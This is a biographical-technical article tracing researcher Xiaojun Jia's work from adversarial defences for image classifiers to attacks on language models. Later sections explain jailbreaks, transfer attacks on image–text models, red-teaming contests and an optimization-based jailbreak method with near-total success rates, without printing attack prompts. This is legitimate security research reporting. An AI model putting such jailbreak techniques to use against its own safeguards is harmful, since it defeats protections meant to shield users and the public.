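# Xiaojun Jia's research career, from adversarial training of image classifiers to the security of language models

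## Who is Xiaojun Jia, and where did Jia train and work?

Xiaojun Jia is a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Jia studies the security of machine-learning models, including how an attacker can make a model misbehave and what its builders can do about it. Jia's early work, from 2018 on, was on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. Jia spent much of a doctorate in Beijing trying to make these classifiers harder to fool. After moving to Singapore in 2023, Jia turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and studied whether their safeguards hold up against deliberate attacks.

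Jia's career is of interest mainly because it moved from image classifiers to language models. Research on fooling image classifiers and research on breaking chatbot safeguards use different vocabularies and standards of success, and people who read about one may never come across the other. Jia has published in both, partly with the same co-authors. On a personal homepage, Jia lists computer vision, adversarial attacks, adversarial training (training a model on inputs made to fool it) and reinforcement learning as doctoral research interests. Jia's current interests are listed there as attacks on the safeguards of language models and attacks that carry over between vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text.

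### Education and posts

The dates below are the ones Jia gives on the homepage.

| Period | Institution | Role |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 – June 2018 | China University of Geosciences, School of Information Engineering | Bachelor's student |
| June 2018 – July 2023 | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, School of Cyberspace Security | Doctoral student under Xiaochun Cao |
| May 2020 – February 2022 | Tencent AI Lab | Research intern |
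| March 2022 – February or July 2023 | Alibaba's security group | Research intern |
| February – September 2023 | Torr Vision Group, University of Oxford | Visiting student (remote) |
| August 2023 – present | Nanyang Technological University | Research fellow with Yang Liu |

Jia gives two end dates for the Alibaba internship on the homepage, February 2023 in the biography at the top and July in the list of internships further down. If the internship ended in February, the Oxford visit began right after it. If it lasted until July, it ended with the doctorate and overlapped with the Oxford visit for some months, which is quite possible for a remote visit. The Oxford visit also ran about a month into the NTU job.

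Jia held research internships for more than half of the 62-month doctorate, 34 months by the shorter count and 39 by the longer one. At least one of the main doctoral papers came out of them.

### The university and the institute

Jia's degree is from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, but Jia's papers from those years list the Institute of Information Engineering of the Chinese Academy of Sciences first. *ComDefend* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2018), which presents a method that cleans up images before they reach the classifier, lists Jia and Cao at the Institute and at a cybersecurity research centre at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Its title page does not mention the university. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which presents a form of adversarial training in which a second network learns to choose the attacks, lists Jia and Cao at the Institute first and at the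 university's School of Cyberspace Security second. Both papers give an Institute e-mail address for Jia.

Jia's two affiliations are compatible. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national research organisation with many institutes, and the university is its degree-granting arm. Graduate students enrol at the university and commonly do their research at their supervisor's institute. Cao worked at the Institute of Information Engineering, so Jia most likely enrolled at the School of Cyberspace Security and did the research in Cao's group at the Institute, in Beijing. Cao lists the same two affiliations on the 2022 paper, which supports this reading.

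The 2022 paper, part of Jia's doctoral research, came from an internship at Tencent AI Lab in Shenzhen, according to a note on its title page. Jia's own list of posts doesn't include Peng Cheng Laboratory. Cao had the same second affiliation in 2018, so Jia's probably came with the group and was not a separate job.

(The School of Information Engineering, where Jia took the bachelor's degree, is a department of the China University of Geosciences. It is a different body from the Institute of Information Engineering, despite the name.)

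### Jia's position in 2026

Jia was still at NTU in the middle of 2026. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gave that affiliation in February, and the March 2026 version of the homepage lists the NTU post as running to "now". *Seeing Is Not Screening* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026), from June, has the newest title page with an affiliation, and it lists both Jia and Yang Liu at NTU. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists several later papers from the EMNLP 2026 conference on its author page *Xiaojun Jia*, but that page gives no employers. NTU is therefore the best answer for late 2026, though the evidence is about half a year old.

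Jia is a research fellow rather than a professor, but has taken on some of the duties of a senior academic. Jia invites students to get in touch about collaborating, is an associate editor of the journal *Pattern Recognition*, and served on the senior programme committee of a track at the AAAI 2026 conference.

The papers listed under *Xiaojun Jia* in DBLP, a large index of computer-science publications, may not all be Jia's. DBLP's maintainers label the listing a disambiguation page, meaning that they have not assigned its papers to any particular person. Alongside the security papers, it includes several with Meiyan Liang on the analysis of whole-slide images. Jia's own publication list has none of these, and they are probably by someone else with the same name. It is also uncertain whether Jia wrote a 2026 paper on protein language models in the ACL Anthology, because its subject is far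 from that of Jia's other work.

### Main collaborators

Six names recur, roughly in this order.

- Xiaochun Cao supervised the doctorate and has gone on writing with Jia ever since. By February 2026 Cao was at Sun Yat-sen University.
- Xingxing Wei, at Tsinghua University in 2018, co-wrote ComDefend, a 2020 paper on watermarks that fool classifiers, and two later papers on making adversarial training cheaper.
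- Baoyuan Wu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, co-wrote four papers on adversarial training with Jia, among them LAS-AT, for which Wu and Cao were the corresponding authors.
- Jindong Gu was a co-author by 2022, before Jia's Oxford visit. Gu, who was at Oxford in 2026, is first author and Jia second on a 2024 survey of how attacks carry over between models.
- Yihao Huang has been a regular co-author since 2024, on language models and on systems that generate images from text.
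- Yang Liu leads the work at NTU that Jia joined in 2023. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2024) described Liu as a chair professor at NTU and director of Singapore's cybersecurity research office.

The groups overlap a good deal. Cao, Gu, Huang and Liu all co-wrote the 2024 paper on breaking the safeguards of language models, so Jia was still working with collaborators from Beijing and Oxford after moving to Singapore.

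### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The change to a photograph can be too faint for a person to notice, yet the classifier may return the wrong label with high confidence. Jia and colleagues wrote in the ComDefend paper that this happens because a tiny disturbance in the image grows as it passes through the layers of the network.

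Even a model with no layers has the problem, and there the arithmetic fits on one line. Take a classifier with two inputs. It multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −3, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero and "no" if it is below. For the input (0.5, 0.3) the score is

2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1,

so the answer is "yes". Now an attacker may move each number by 0.05 and no more. The first has a positive weight, so lowering it lowers the score. The second has a negative weight, so the attacker raises it. The input becomes (0.45, 0.35), and the score is

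2 × 0.45 − 3 × 0.35 = −0.15.

The answer has changed to "no". Neither number moved far, but both changes lowered the score, by a total of 0.05 × (2 + 3) = 0.25, and the margin was only 0.1. Any step above 0.02 would have changed the answer.

If an attacker can change every input by an amount ε, they can lower a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Each input adds a term to that sum, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If each weight has size 1, a well-chosen change of 0.01 to every input shifts the score by about 31. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about half a point. This is why a classifier that copes with grainy photographs can still fail on an altered one that looks perfect.

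A real classifier is not linear, but it behaves roughly like a linear one near any given image. The gradient, which lists how fast the model's error grows as each input changes, then takes the place of the weights. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this to build an attack called the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. The two-number example is a small version of this attack. Stronger versions take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

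### White-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability

The attacker above knew the weights. An attack made with access to a model's internal parameters is called a white-box attack, and one made without it is called a black-box attack. A black-box attacker can still learn about the weights by querying the model. If the toy classifier returns its score, an attacker who raises the first input by 0.01 and sees the score rise by 0.02 can work out that the input's weight is 2. If it returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker needs more queries. Outsiders who attack a commercial chatbot normally have only black-box access, because the company keeps the parameters private.

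An attacker can also build the attack on a model they do have and hope that it works on the target. Transferability is the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. Suppose a second classifier has learned the same task with slightly different weights, 2.2 and −3.1. It scores the original input at 0.17 and the altered one at −0.095, so the attack transfers without the attacker having seen this model. A third classifier, with weights 3 and −1, gives 1.2 before and 1.0 after, so the attack fails. Transfer depends on how far the two models rely on the same features of the input. Much of Jia's later work is about making transfer more reliable.

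### Safety alignment, jailbreaks and red teaming

Attacks on language models usually try to overcome a refusal. Developers train chatbots to turn down requests for dangerous or illegal help, and researchers in this field call that training safety alignment. Elsewhere, "alignment" often means the broader task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, but Jia's papers mostly use the narrow sense. Lianhe Zaobao's examples of questions that chatbots ordinarily decline to answer include how to trick vulnerable people into investing and how to bully someone online.

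A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-aligned model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods* (University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, 2025) uses the word the same way, for techniques that let users get past a model's guardrails and get an answer to a harmful query.

A jailbreak, like an adversarial example, is an input designed to make a trained model fail, but two differences affect how to interpret the results. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original picture for the attack to prove anything, while a jailbreak can be any text. Wrong labels are also easy to check, whereas a person or another model has to judge whether a chatbot's reply amounts to harmful help. Success rates for jailbreaks therefore depend partly on the judge, and two papers' figures may not be comparable even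 for the same chatbot.

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do, and it can use the same techniques as a hostile attack. Jia lists two results from red-teaming competitions: third place in a subtrack of the competition at the NeurIPS 2023 conference, a few months after arriving at NTU, and first place in a 2024 contest on models that handle both images and text.

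## How did Jia's doctoral work try to make image classifiers robust?

Jia's doctoral work took two approaches. ComDefend, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019, cleans each image before it reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier. The later papers use adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Adversarial training has lasted better. In 2020 an outside group found that ComDefend gave little protection against an attacker who could query it, while Jia's adversarially trained models were still on the field's main leaderboard in 2026.

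### ComDefend: cleaning the image first

An adversarial change is small, so removing an image's finest detail may remove the change too, while leaving an image that still looks like a cat. ComDefend removes the detail with two neural networks. A colour image normally uses 24 bits for each pixel, 8 each for red, green and blue. A compression network cuts this to 12 bits, a reconstruction network rebuilds a full image from those bits, and the classifier labels the rebuilt image.

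Jia and colleagues trained the pair on 50,000 ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes. They needed no adversarial examples for this, unlike the makers of HGD, a denoiser that had won a defence contest in 2017. They trained both networks together to minimise

L(θ₁, θ₂) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Rec(θ₂, Com(θ₁, x) + φ) − x‖² + λ‖Com(θ₁, x)‖²

Here x is an image, N is the number of images, Com and Rec are the two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and φ is random Gaussian noise. The first term is the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. The second, scaled by λ, penalises large values in the compressed code, which encourages more zeros.

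ComDefend's compression network produces 12 numbers for each pixel, and a sigmoid function squeezes each one into the range from 0 to 1. ComDefend then rounds each number to 0 or 1, which leaves 12 bits per pixel. A network trained without noise stores much of the picture in intermediate values, such as the difference between 0.3 and 0.4, and rounding destroys that information. Jia and colleagues therefore added noise before the sigmoid during training. The noise obscures small differences, so the network learns to use large positive and negative numbers, which the sigmoid turns into values so close to 1 and 0 that rounding loses little information.

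The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-50, a common type of classifier, labelled correctly. An attack strength of 8 means that each pixel value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For the last column, the classifier was also retrained on images that had passed through ComDefend.

| Attack | No defence | ComDefend at test time only | ComDefend in training and testing |
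|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 92 | 91 | 92 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 20 | 84 | 89 |
| BIM | 0 | 41 | 47 |
| DeepFool | 1 | 88 | 90 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 87 | 90 |

(The paper's text disagrees with its tables in places. For BIM at strength 16 it gives 31% for both ways of using ComDefend, where the table has 34% and 40%.)

ComDefend is much weaker against BIM (the basic iterative method, the multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method) than against the other attacks. This is probably because DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that alters the label, so their images end up just across the boundary between two classes, and almost any disturbance can push them back. BIM continues past that point and uses more of the change it is allowed. The scores near 90% are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

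ComDefend reduced clean accuracy more and protected less on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in many more classes. It lowered a ResNet-101's accuracy on clean images from 76% to 67%. Under BIM at strength 8, the network scored 12% with ComDefend and 36% with HGD, although HGD reduced clean accuracy further, to 54%. In a second ImageNet comparison, Jia and colleagues lowered the strength of the iterative attack to 3 and 5, arguing that people can see the noise at 8 and above. Jia's later papers use 8 as the normal strength.

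The attacks were also a fairly easy test of ComDefend. Jia and colleagues appear to have made the adversarial images against the classifier alone and only then passed them through ComDefend. An attacker who knew about the cleaning step would design images to fool ComDefend and the classifier together.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) ran a test closer to that, using query-based black-box attacks on nine recent defences, including ComDefend. The attacker sends training images to the defended classifier, records the labels it returns, and trains a substitute model on the labelled images. The substitute imitates the classifier and its defence together. The attacker then uses white-box methods to make adversarial examples against the substitute, and relies on these to fool the real target too.

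Mahmood and colleagues measured each defence by subtraction, taking accuracy under attack with the defence and deducting accuracy under the same attack without it. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine gained less than 25 percentage points against every attack. ComDefend was one of the seven. When the attacker had all the training data, it performed as follows against untargeted attacks, which succeed if they produce any wrong label:

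| Attack run on the substitute | Accuracy with no defence (%) | Gain from ComDefend (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 33.4 | +13.3 |
| Iterative version of it | 38.7 | +9.7 |
| Momentum iterative method | 25.9 | +8.4 |
| Projected gradient descent | 37.4 | +10.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.6 | −1.9 |

The last row means little because that attack hardly worked on the undefended model, so there was nothing to gain. Clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points. ComDefend's gains were also unstable. Against the momentum method, it lost 6 to 7 points when the attacker had half or three-quarters of the training data, which is odd because a better-informed attacker should do more damage.

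Mahmood and colleagues found that ComDefend gave a gain of about 10 points, compared with 40 to 90 in the original paper. The two studies used different classifiers and attacks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the drop is too big for those differences alone to explain. Mahmood and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to claim any defence was broken, and their results don't show that ComDefend was. They suggested that part of the 10-point gain came from ComDefend's extra layers, which make the system harder to imitate. In that case, a deeper classifier might do just as well.

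### LAS-AT: learning how to attack during training

Aleksander Madry and colleagues had written adversarial training down as a minimax problem:

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ Ω of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

The inner problem is to find the change δ, within an allowed set Ω, that makes the error L as large as possible for an image x with correct label y. The outer problem is to adjust the classifier's weights w to make that worst-case error small on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several gradient steps and pulls the result back inside the allowed set after each one. PGD is essentially BIM, the attack that ComDefend handled worst.

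The attack typically uses the same settings for every image throughout training, such as a maximum change of 8 and ten steps of size 2. These fixed settings make the attack stronger than necessary early on, when a weak one already fools the classifier, and perhaps too weak later. Other teams had written schedules by hand that moved from weak attacks to strong ones. In LAS-AT, an oral paper at CVPR 2022 that came out of the Tencent internship, Jia and colleagues trained a second network to choose the settings.

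This strategy network takes an image and gives probabilities for each possible setting: a maximum change from 3 to 15, a step size from 1 to 6, and from 3 to 15 steps. The training algorithm draws one combination at random from these probabilities, runs the attack with it, and trains the classifier on the result. With a for the chosen settings and θ for the strategy network's weights, the objective becomes

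min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over θ of E over a ~ p(a | x; θ) of (L₁ + αL₂ + βL₃) ]

L₁ is the classifier's error on the adversarial example. Used alone, it would reward the strategy network for making that error as large as possible, whether or not the classifier learned anything from the example. To measure the learning, the algorithm makes one trial update to the classifier using the adversarial example and then tests the updated version. L₂ is minus the updated classifier's error under a fixed reference attack, and L₃ is minus its error on the clean image. A good strategy therefore raises the classifier's error before the update but leaves it more robust to attack and still accurate on clean images afterward. Jia and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 4.

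Ordinary gradient descent cannot train the strategy network, because its output is a choice. There is no such thing as 7.3 attack steps, and no derivative runs from the finished adversarial example back to the decision to take seven steps and not eight. Jia and colleagues got round this with REINFORCE, an estimator from reinforcement learning. Write L₀ for the sum of the three terms. The average of L₀ depends on θ through the probabilities p(a), and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. So

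∇_θ E[L₀] = E[ L₀ · ∇_θ log p(a | x; θ) ]

We can compute the right-hand side because it needs only the value of L₀ and the derivative of the strategy network's own probabilities. The algorithm tries some settings, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The strategy network learned a schedule much like the handmade ones. It used the whole range of strengths at the start and mostly a few large values by the end.

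LAS-AT works on top of other forms of adversarial training. Jia and colleagues combined it with three of them, using a network called WideResNet-34-10 (WRN34-10) on CIFAR-10:

| Base method | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 51.69 → 53.58 | 85.17 → 86.23 |
| TRADES | 53.40 → 54.15 | 85.72 → 85.24 |
| AWP | 53.90 → 55.52 | 85.57 → 87.74 |

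AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, three white-box and one black-box. It has become the standard test because it is hard to pass by accident. One rival method in the same paper kept 59.54% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 40.30% under AutoAttack. AWP, the strongest base method here, also disturbs the classifier's weights during training. Adding LAS-AT to AWP raised robust accuracy by 1.62 points and clean accuracy by 2.17 points, which is unusual because improving one normally lowers the other. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, adding LAS-AT raised AWP's accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.86% to 30.77%.

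The gains are modest but fairly consistent, though it is harder to tell what each loss term contributes. On the smaller ResNet18, Jia and colleagues got 49.06% accuracy under AutoAttack with L₁ alone and 49.89% with all three terms. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so sampling error is about half a point, and adding L₂ or L₃ separately changed the result by less than that. Their lead over the best earlier model trained without extra data, 57.61% to 57.20% using a much larger network, is also smaller than that. Their proof that the training converges assumes that the objective is strongly concave in the strategy network's weights, which is generally not true of deep networks.

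LAS-AT also takes longer to train. On ResNet18, it increased training time by 40%, from 261 minutes to 365, even with a setting chosen partly to save time. Updating the strategy network at every step would have taken 1,378 minutes.

### Fast adversarial training and why it collapses

Even ordinary adversarial training takes a lot of computation. With a ten-step attack, each batch of images needs ten gradient computations to make the adversarial examples and one more to train on them. Fast adversarial training uses a single step, so it needs two computations instead of eleven. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a similar ratio in training times in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, recording 265 minutes for PGD training on a ResNet18 and 51 for a one-step method.

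The one-step method has a serious fault called catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well at first, but then robust accuracy falls to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Testing only on clean images would not reveal the failure. In the 51-minute run, clean accuracy rose from 73.81% at the most robust point to 83.82% at the end, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.07% to 0.00%.

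Jia and colleagues examined the adversarial examples generated during training. The examples' success rate dropped sharply at the collapse, around epoch 20 for the plain method and epoch 74 when each attack began from a random starting point. A single gradient step finds the worst change only if the classifier's error grows linearly across the whole allowed region. Once the error surface curves enough, the step produces an example that doesn't fool the classifier. The classifier then trains on these ineffective examples and loses its resistance to effective ones.

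Two-step PGD did not collapse in their runs. They noted that two-step PGD amounts to one-step training with a better starting point, namely the result of an earlier step. That extra step costs another gradient computation, but the algorithm has already made plenty of adversarial changes earlier in training, and it can simply keep them:

δ_new = clip[ δ_old + s · sign(∇ₓ L(f_w(x + δ_old), y)) ]

Here s is the step size, and "clip" keeps every pixel change within the limit. Jia and colleagues tried three sources for δ_old: the previous batch (FGSM-BP), the same image in the previous epoch (FGSM-EP), and a running combination of that image's gradients from all earlier epochs (FGSM-MEP). They also added a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs for the starting point and the finished example.

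| Method (ResNet18, CIFAR-10) | AutoAttack, best point (%) | AutoAttack, end of training (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.68 | 48.93 | 265 |
| One step, random start | 37.07 | 0.00 | 51 |
| NuAT, an earlier fast method | 49.09 | 48.70 | 104 |
| FGSM-BP | 47.47 | 47.17 | 73 |
| FGSM-EP | 47.94 | 46.83 | 73 |
| FGSM-MEP | 49.00 | 49.00 | 73 |

FGSM-MEP matches full PGD training in little more than a quarter of the time. On CIFAR-100, it also did this, scoring 25.67% after 83 minutes of training, compared with 25.48% after 284 minutes for PGD.

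The stored changes explain only part of this result. Without the penalty, FGSM-MEP avoids collapse and takes 51 minutes, 22 fewer than with it, but reaches only 43.99%. With the penalty and an ordinary random start, the one-step method also avoids collapse and reaches 46.80%. Either the stored changes or the penalty was therefore enough to prevent collapse in these runs, but the penalty accounts for more of the final accuracy.

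Storage also limits FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP, which keep a full set of pixel changes for every training image. That is about 150 million numbers for CIFAR-10, which fit easily in memory, but nearly 200 billion for ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images at the usual 224 by 224 pixels. Jia and colleagues therefore used only FGSM-BP on ImageNet. At strength 8, it kept 14.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD after 63.7 hours of training. The random-start method kept 0%, and an older method that reuses gradients reached 12.92% in twice the time.

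In the journal version, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), Jia, Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to earlier gradients that had produced successful attacks. They also averaged the classifier's weights over training, a common way to get a steadier model. Plain averaging raised the random-start method's best AutoAttack score from 37.07% to 45.15%, but the score still ended at zero because the average included more and more collapsed models. Jia and colleagues then reduced any model's share of the average if its training attacks were failing, and the run ended at 46.57% with no measurable extra time. FGSM-SDI, another of Jia's methods from this period, trained a separate network to generate the starting points. It also worked, but training that network used up much of the time that fast training is meant to save.

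### Robust image classification in 2026

Researchers now compare these methods mostly on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists Jia's models as 43rd on CIFAR-10 and 17th on CIFAR-100. Their network types match those of the largest LAS-AT models, so these are almost certainly the entries that scored 57.61% and 31.92% in 2022.

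The top scores have risen considerably since then. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains a copy of the CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. The leading model had 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy. It was trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, while LAS-AT used no extra data, so the 13-point gap reflects data as well as method. By June 2026, an even larger network ranked first.

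The problem is still unsolved, even on this small benchmark. The leading model in 2024 got nearly three in ten images wrong when an attacker could shift each pixel value by about 3% of its range. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024. Interest may have faded since then, or the list may just be out of date. New defences still appear. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests one on WRN34-10 under AutoAttack, the same set-up Jia used in 2022. The defence still loses some clean accuracy in exchange for robustness.

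All these scores also measure robustness to one kind of attack, a faint change spread over the whole image. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that no single defence covers every threat. Their list of physical attacks includes stickers, projected light, printed clothing and Jia's own 2020 watermark attack, which they class as a patch. A patch changes a small area a great deal, and a high AutoAttack score doesn't guarantee robustness to that kind of change.

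## How did Jia move from image classifiers to language models?

Jia moved from image classifiers to language models over about a year, and the two kinds of work overlapped. Jia started at NTU in August 2023 and within about three months was competing in a contest on breaking language models. Jia's first paper on jailbreaks followed in May 2024, while papers on fast adversarial training kept appearing until June. These dates are fairly firm, but Jia's homepage gives no reasons for the move, so any account of motive is an inference from whom Jia worked with and when.

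### Yang Liu's group at NTU

Liu came to AI from software security. Liu's page at Nanyang Technological University, where the news stops in May 2021, lists work on proving programs correct, detecting malware and finding vulnerabilities in code. It also lists tools for testing neural networks, the earliest from 2018. One of them, DeepHunter, uses a technique called fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs until one makes it fail. This is similar to searching for adversarial examples, and by 2020 Liu had also co-written attacks on speaker recognition and on software that tracks objects in video. Jia's skills would have suited Liu's group even without language models.

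Liu's group was already jailbreaking commercial chatbots when Jia arrived. It had begun that project, called Masterkey, in May 2023, and by July Liu had co-written two preprints on jailbreaks. Jia was not an author of either preprint but later cited both.

Liu also runs a national funding programme. In *CSA Establishes CyberSG R&D Programme Office* (2023), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore announced S$62 million over four years for a new office at NTU, with Liu as executive director. The office started work in August 2023, the month Jia joined. According to its *About Us* page, it funds projects from early concepts to field-tested products and trains people for Singapore's cybersecurity industry. It was still running grant calls in November 2025, when the agency announced about S$16 million for 18 projects in *18 Projects Awarded a Total of $16 million in Funding* (2025). It is unknown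 whether any of this money pays for Jia's post.

Liu's third role is director of NTU's Cyber Security Research Centre. NTU's *Our People*, in a version from August 2025 or later, lists the centre's twelve research fellows and one senior research fellow. Jia is not among them, although two of Jia's co-authors, Tianlin Li and Xinfeng Li, apparently are. Jia may hold a post elsewhere in Liu's group, or the list may be incomplete.

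A research fellow at NTU has a doctorate and mostly does research. A December 2024 advertisement for a post at Liu's centre, *Research Fellow (Computer Science/Artificial Intelligence)*, lists the duties as building systems of several language-model agents, investigating their security, writing papers and drafting research proposals. A 2025 advertisement, *Research Fellow (Computer Science/Software Engineering/Artificial Intelligence)*, mentions experience with jailbreaks and adversarial attacks, though it doesn't name Liu's group. Both appeared after Jia's appointment, so they are only a rough guide to Jia's duties.

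### From August 2023 to July 2025

| Date | Event | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Jia starts at NTU; a preprint on fast adversarial training appears | Image classifiers |
| October 2023 | Preprint of a survey of transferability | Mostly image classifiers |
| November 2023 | Entries close for the NeurIPS red-teaming contest | Language models |
| December 2023 | Third place in that contest; preprint of an attack on image–text models | Language and image–text models |
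| February 2024 | Preprint of an attack on image generators | Text-to-image models |
| March 2024 | Journal paper on fast adversarial training; second image–text preprint | Image classifiers and image–text models |
| May 2024 | Preprint of the jailbreak paper | Language models |
| June 2024 | Journal paper on fast adversarial training, with Liu | Image classifiers |
| July 2024 | Singapore's contest on language-model security opens, with Jia among the organisers | Language models |
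| August 2024 | First place in the CCDM red-teaming contest | Image–text models |
| January 2025 | The ICLR conference accepts the jailbreak paper | Language models |
| July 2025 | First place in a security contest at an IJCAI workshop | Large generative models |

The NeurIPS contest is the earliest firm evidence of Jia working on language models. Entrants in its red-teaming track had to jailbreak a model into specific undesirable behaviours, according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023). The base-model subtrack, which used the smaller model, ran from 26 July to 6 November 2023, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023). So Jia was working on language models by early November, and could have begun before starting at NTU.

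Software picked the ten best teams and the organisers then ranked them by hand, according to Mazeika's (2023) message to entrants, *TDC 2023 Update*. The claim of third place comes from Jia's own report. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, written by a team that came fourth in the same subtrack, is consistent with that claim but does not independently confirm it.

Jia reports taking second place in two contests in 2021, one on detecting logos and one on securing face recognition. Jia also reports first places in 2024 and 2025, in contests on attacking large generative models or on their security.

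By mid-2024 Jia was also helping to run a contest. In *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (2024), Jia, Huang and colleagues report on the competition, which AI Singapore (the national AI programme) and Liu's CyberSG office organised. In the first track, from 2 July to 25 September 2024, teams had to find weaknesses in language models. The organisers planned a second track on defences for January 2025.

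Jia's publication list changed more slowly. Of the eleven papers dated 2024 on the homepage, two are about image–text models and none is mainly about language models. Of the eight dated 2025, six are about language models, image–text models or image generators. The 2025 list is incomplete, since Jia's news items mention more papers. Publication can come a year or more after the research, so Jia must have shifted focus earlier than these counts suggest.

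Three of the eleven papers from 2024 are on fast adversarial training. Jia, Li and colleagues (2024) published *Fast Propagation is Better* in March. The journal version of the paper on prior-guided knowledge, by Jia and colleagues, lists NTU among its affiliations. The third is the journal version of *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which came out on 27 June 2024, about four weeks after the jailbreak preprint, with Liu as a co-author. When Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) posted the paper on 22 August 2023, Jia still gave the Beijing institute as an affiliation and Liu was not an author.

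Liu's name suggests that some of the revision took place at NTU, but it is weak evidence that Liu shaped the work, because Liu co-writes so many papers. The total was above 500 according to the abstract for a May 2024 talk, PolyU's *A Road Towards an Interaction between Cyber Security and AIGC* (2024), and above 600 according to a profile from eleven months later, SCAI's *LIU Yang* (2025). At least two of the three papers on fast adversarial training also had preprints from 2023, so the three papers show that Jia was still finishing this work in 2024, but not that Jia was starting anything new on it.

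### The survey and the image–text papers

Oxford probably influenced Jia's work on transferability more than NTU did. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) first posted *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* in October 2023, just after Jia's remote visit to the Torr Vision Group. The last author is Philip Torr, after whom the Oxford group is named, and Liu is not an author. Jia had already studied transfer in a 2023 conference paper on three-dimensional shapes.

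Gu and colleagues measure transfer by the fooling rate. If 200 adversarial examples fool the model they were made on and 90 of them also fool a second model, the rate is 45%. Attacks usually fail to transfer because they overfit to the first model, exploiting quirks that the second doesn't share. Many of the remedies they review make the attack work under varied conditions, such as when the image is resized or shifted. Others train a separate network that generates adversarial changes in a single pass.

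They also warn that the choice of target models affects the fooling rate enough to change which method performs best. This matters for Jia's later papers because a good transfer result on two or three models may not hold on a fourth.

Most of the survey is about image classifiers. The May 2024 version has a short passage on jailbreaks that transfer between language models, and it describes image–text models as a particular challenge for transfer. Jia had already begun working on that problem. In the December 2023 paper *OT-Attack*, Han, Jia and colleagues (2023) tried to make adversarial examples that disrupt how a model matches pictures with captions and still work on models they were not made for. Dongchen Han and Jia contributed equally, and Liu, Gu and Xiaochun Cao were co-authors.

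An earlier method made several altered copies of a picture and averaged their similarity to all of its captions. A copy zoomed in on a dog therefore counted equally towards a caption about the dog and one about the park behind it. Han and colleagues gave more weight to the pairs of copies and captions that fit best, using optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching two sets with the least total mismatch. Their adversarial examples transferred better between the research models they tested than the earlier method's did. They also reported misleading GPT-4 and Bing Chat with larger changes to the images.

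The method is still an image attack, with a limit on how far the pixels can change, but its targets now include systems that answer in text. Jia continued this work as corresponding author of *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*, posted in March 2024. From late 2023, Jia was working on image–text models and language models at the same time, so the move from images to language did not happen in one step.

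### The 2024 jailbreak paper

In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), Jia, Pang and colleagues made an existing automated attack more efficient and reported nearly 100% success on four open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters. ("Open-weight" means that anyone can download the parameters.)

Eight people at four institutions wrote it. Jia, Yihao Huang and Liu were at NTU, Gu was at Oxford, and Cao was at Sun Yat-sen University. The other three, Tianyu Pang, Chao Du and Min Lin, were at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, part of the internet company Sea. At least one other research fellow under Liu also worked with these three.

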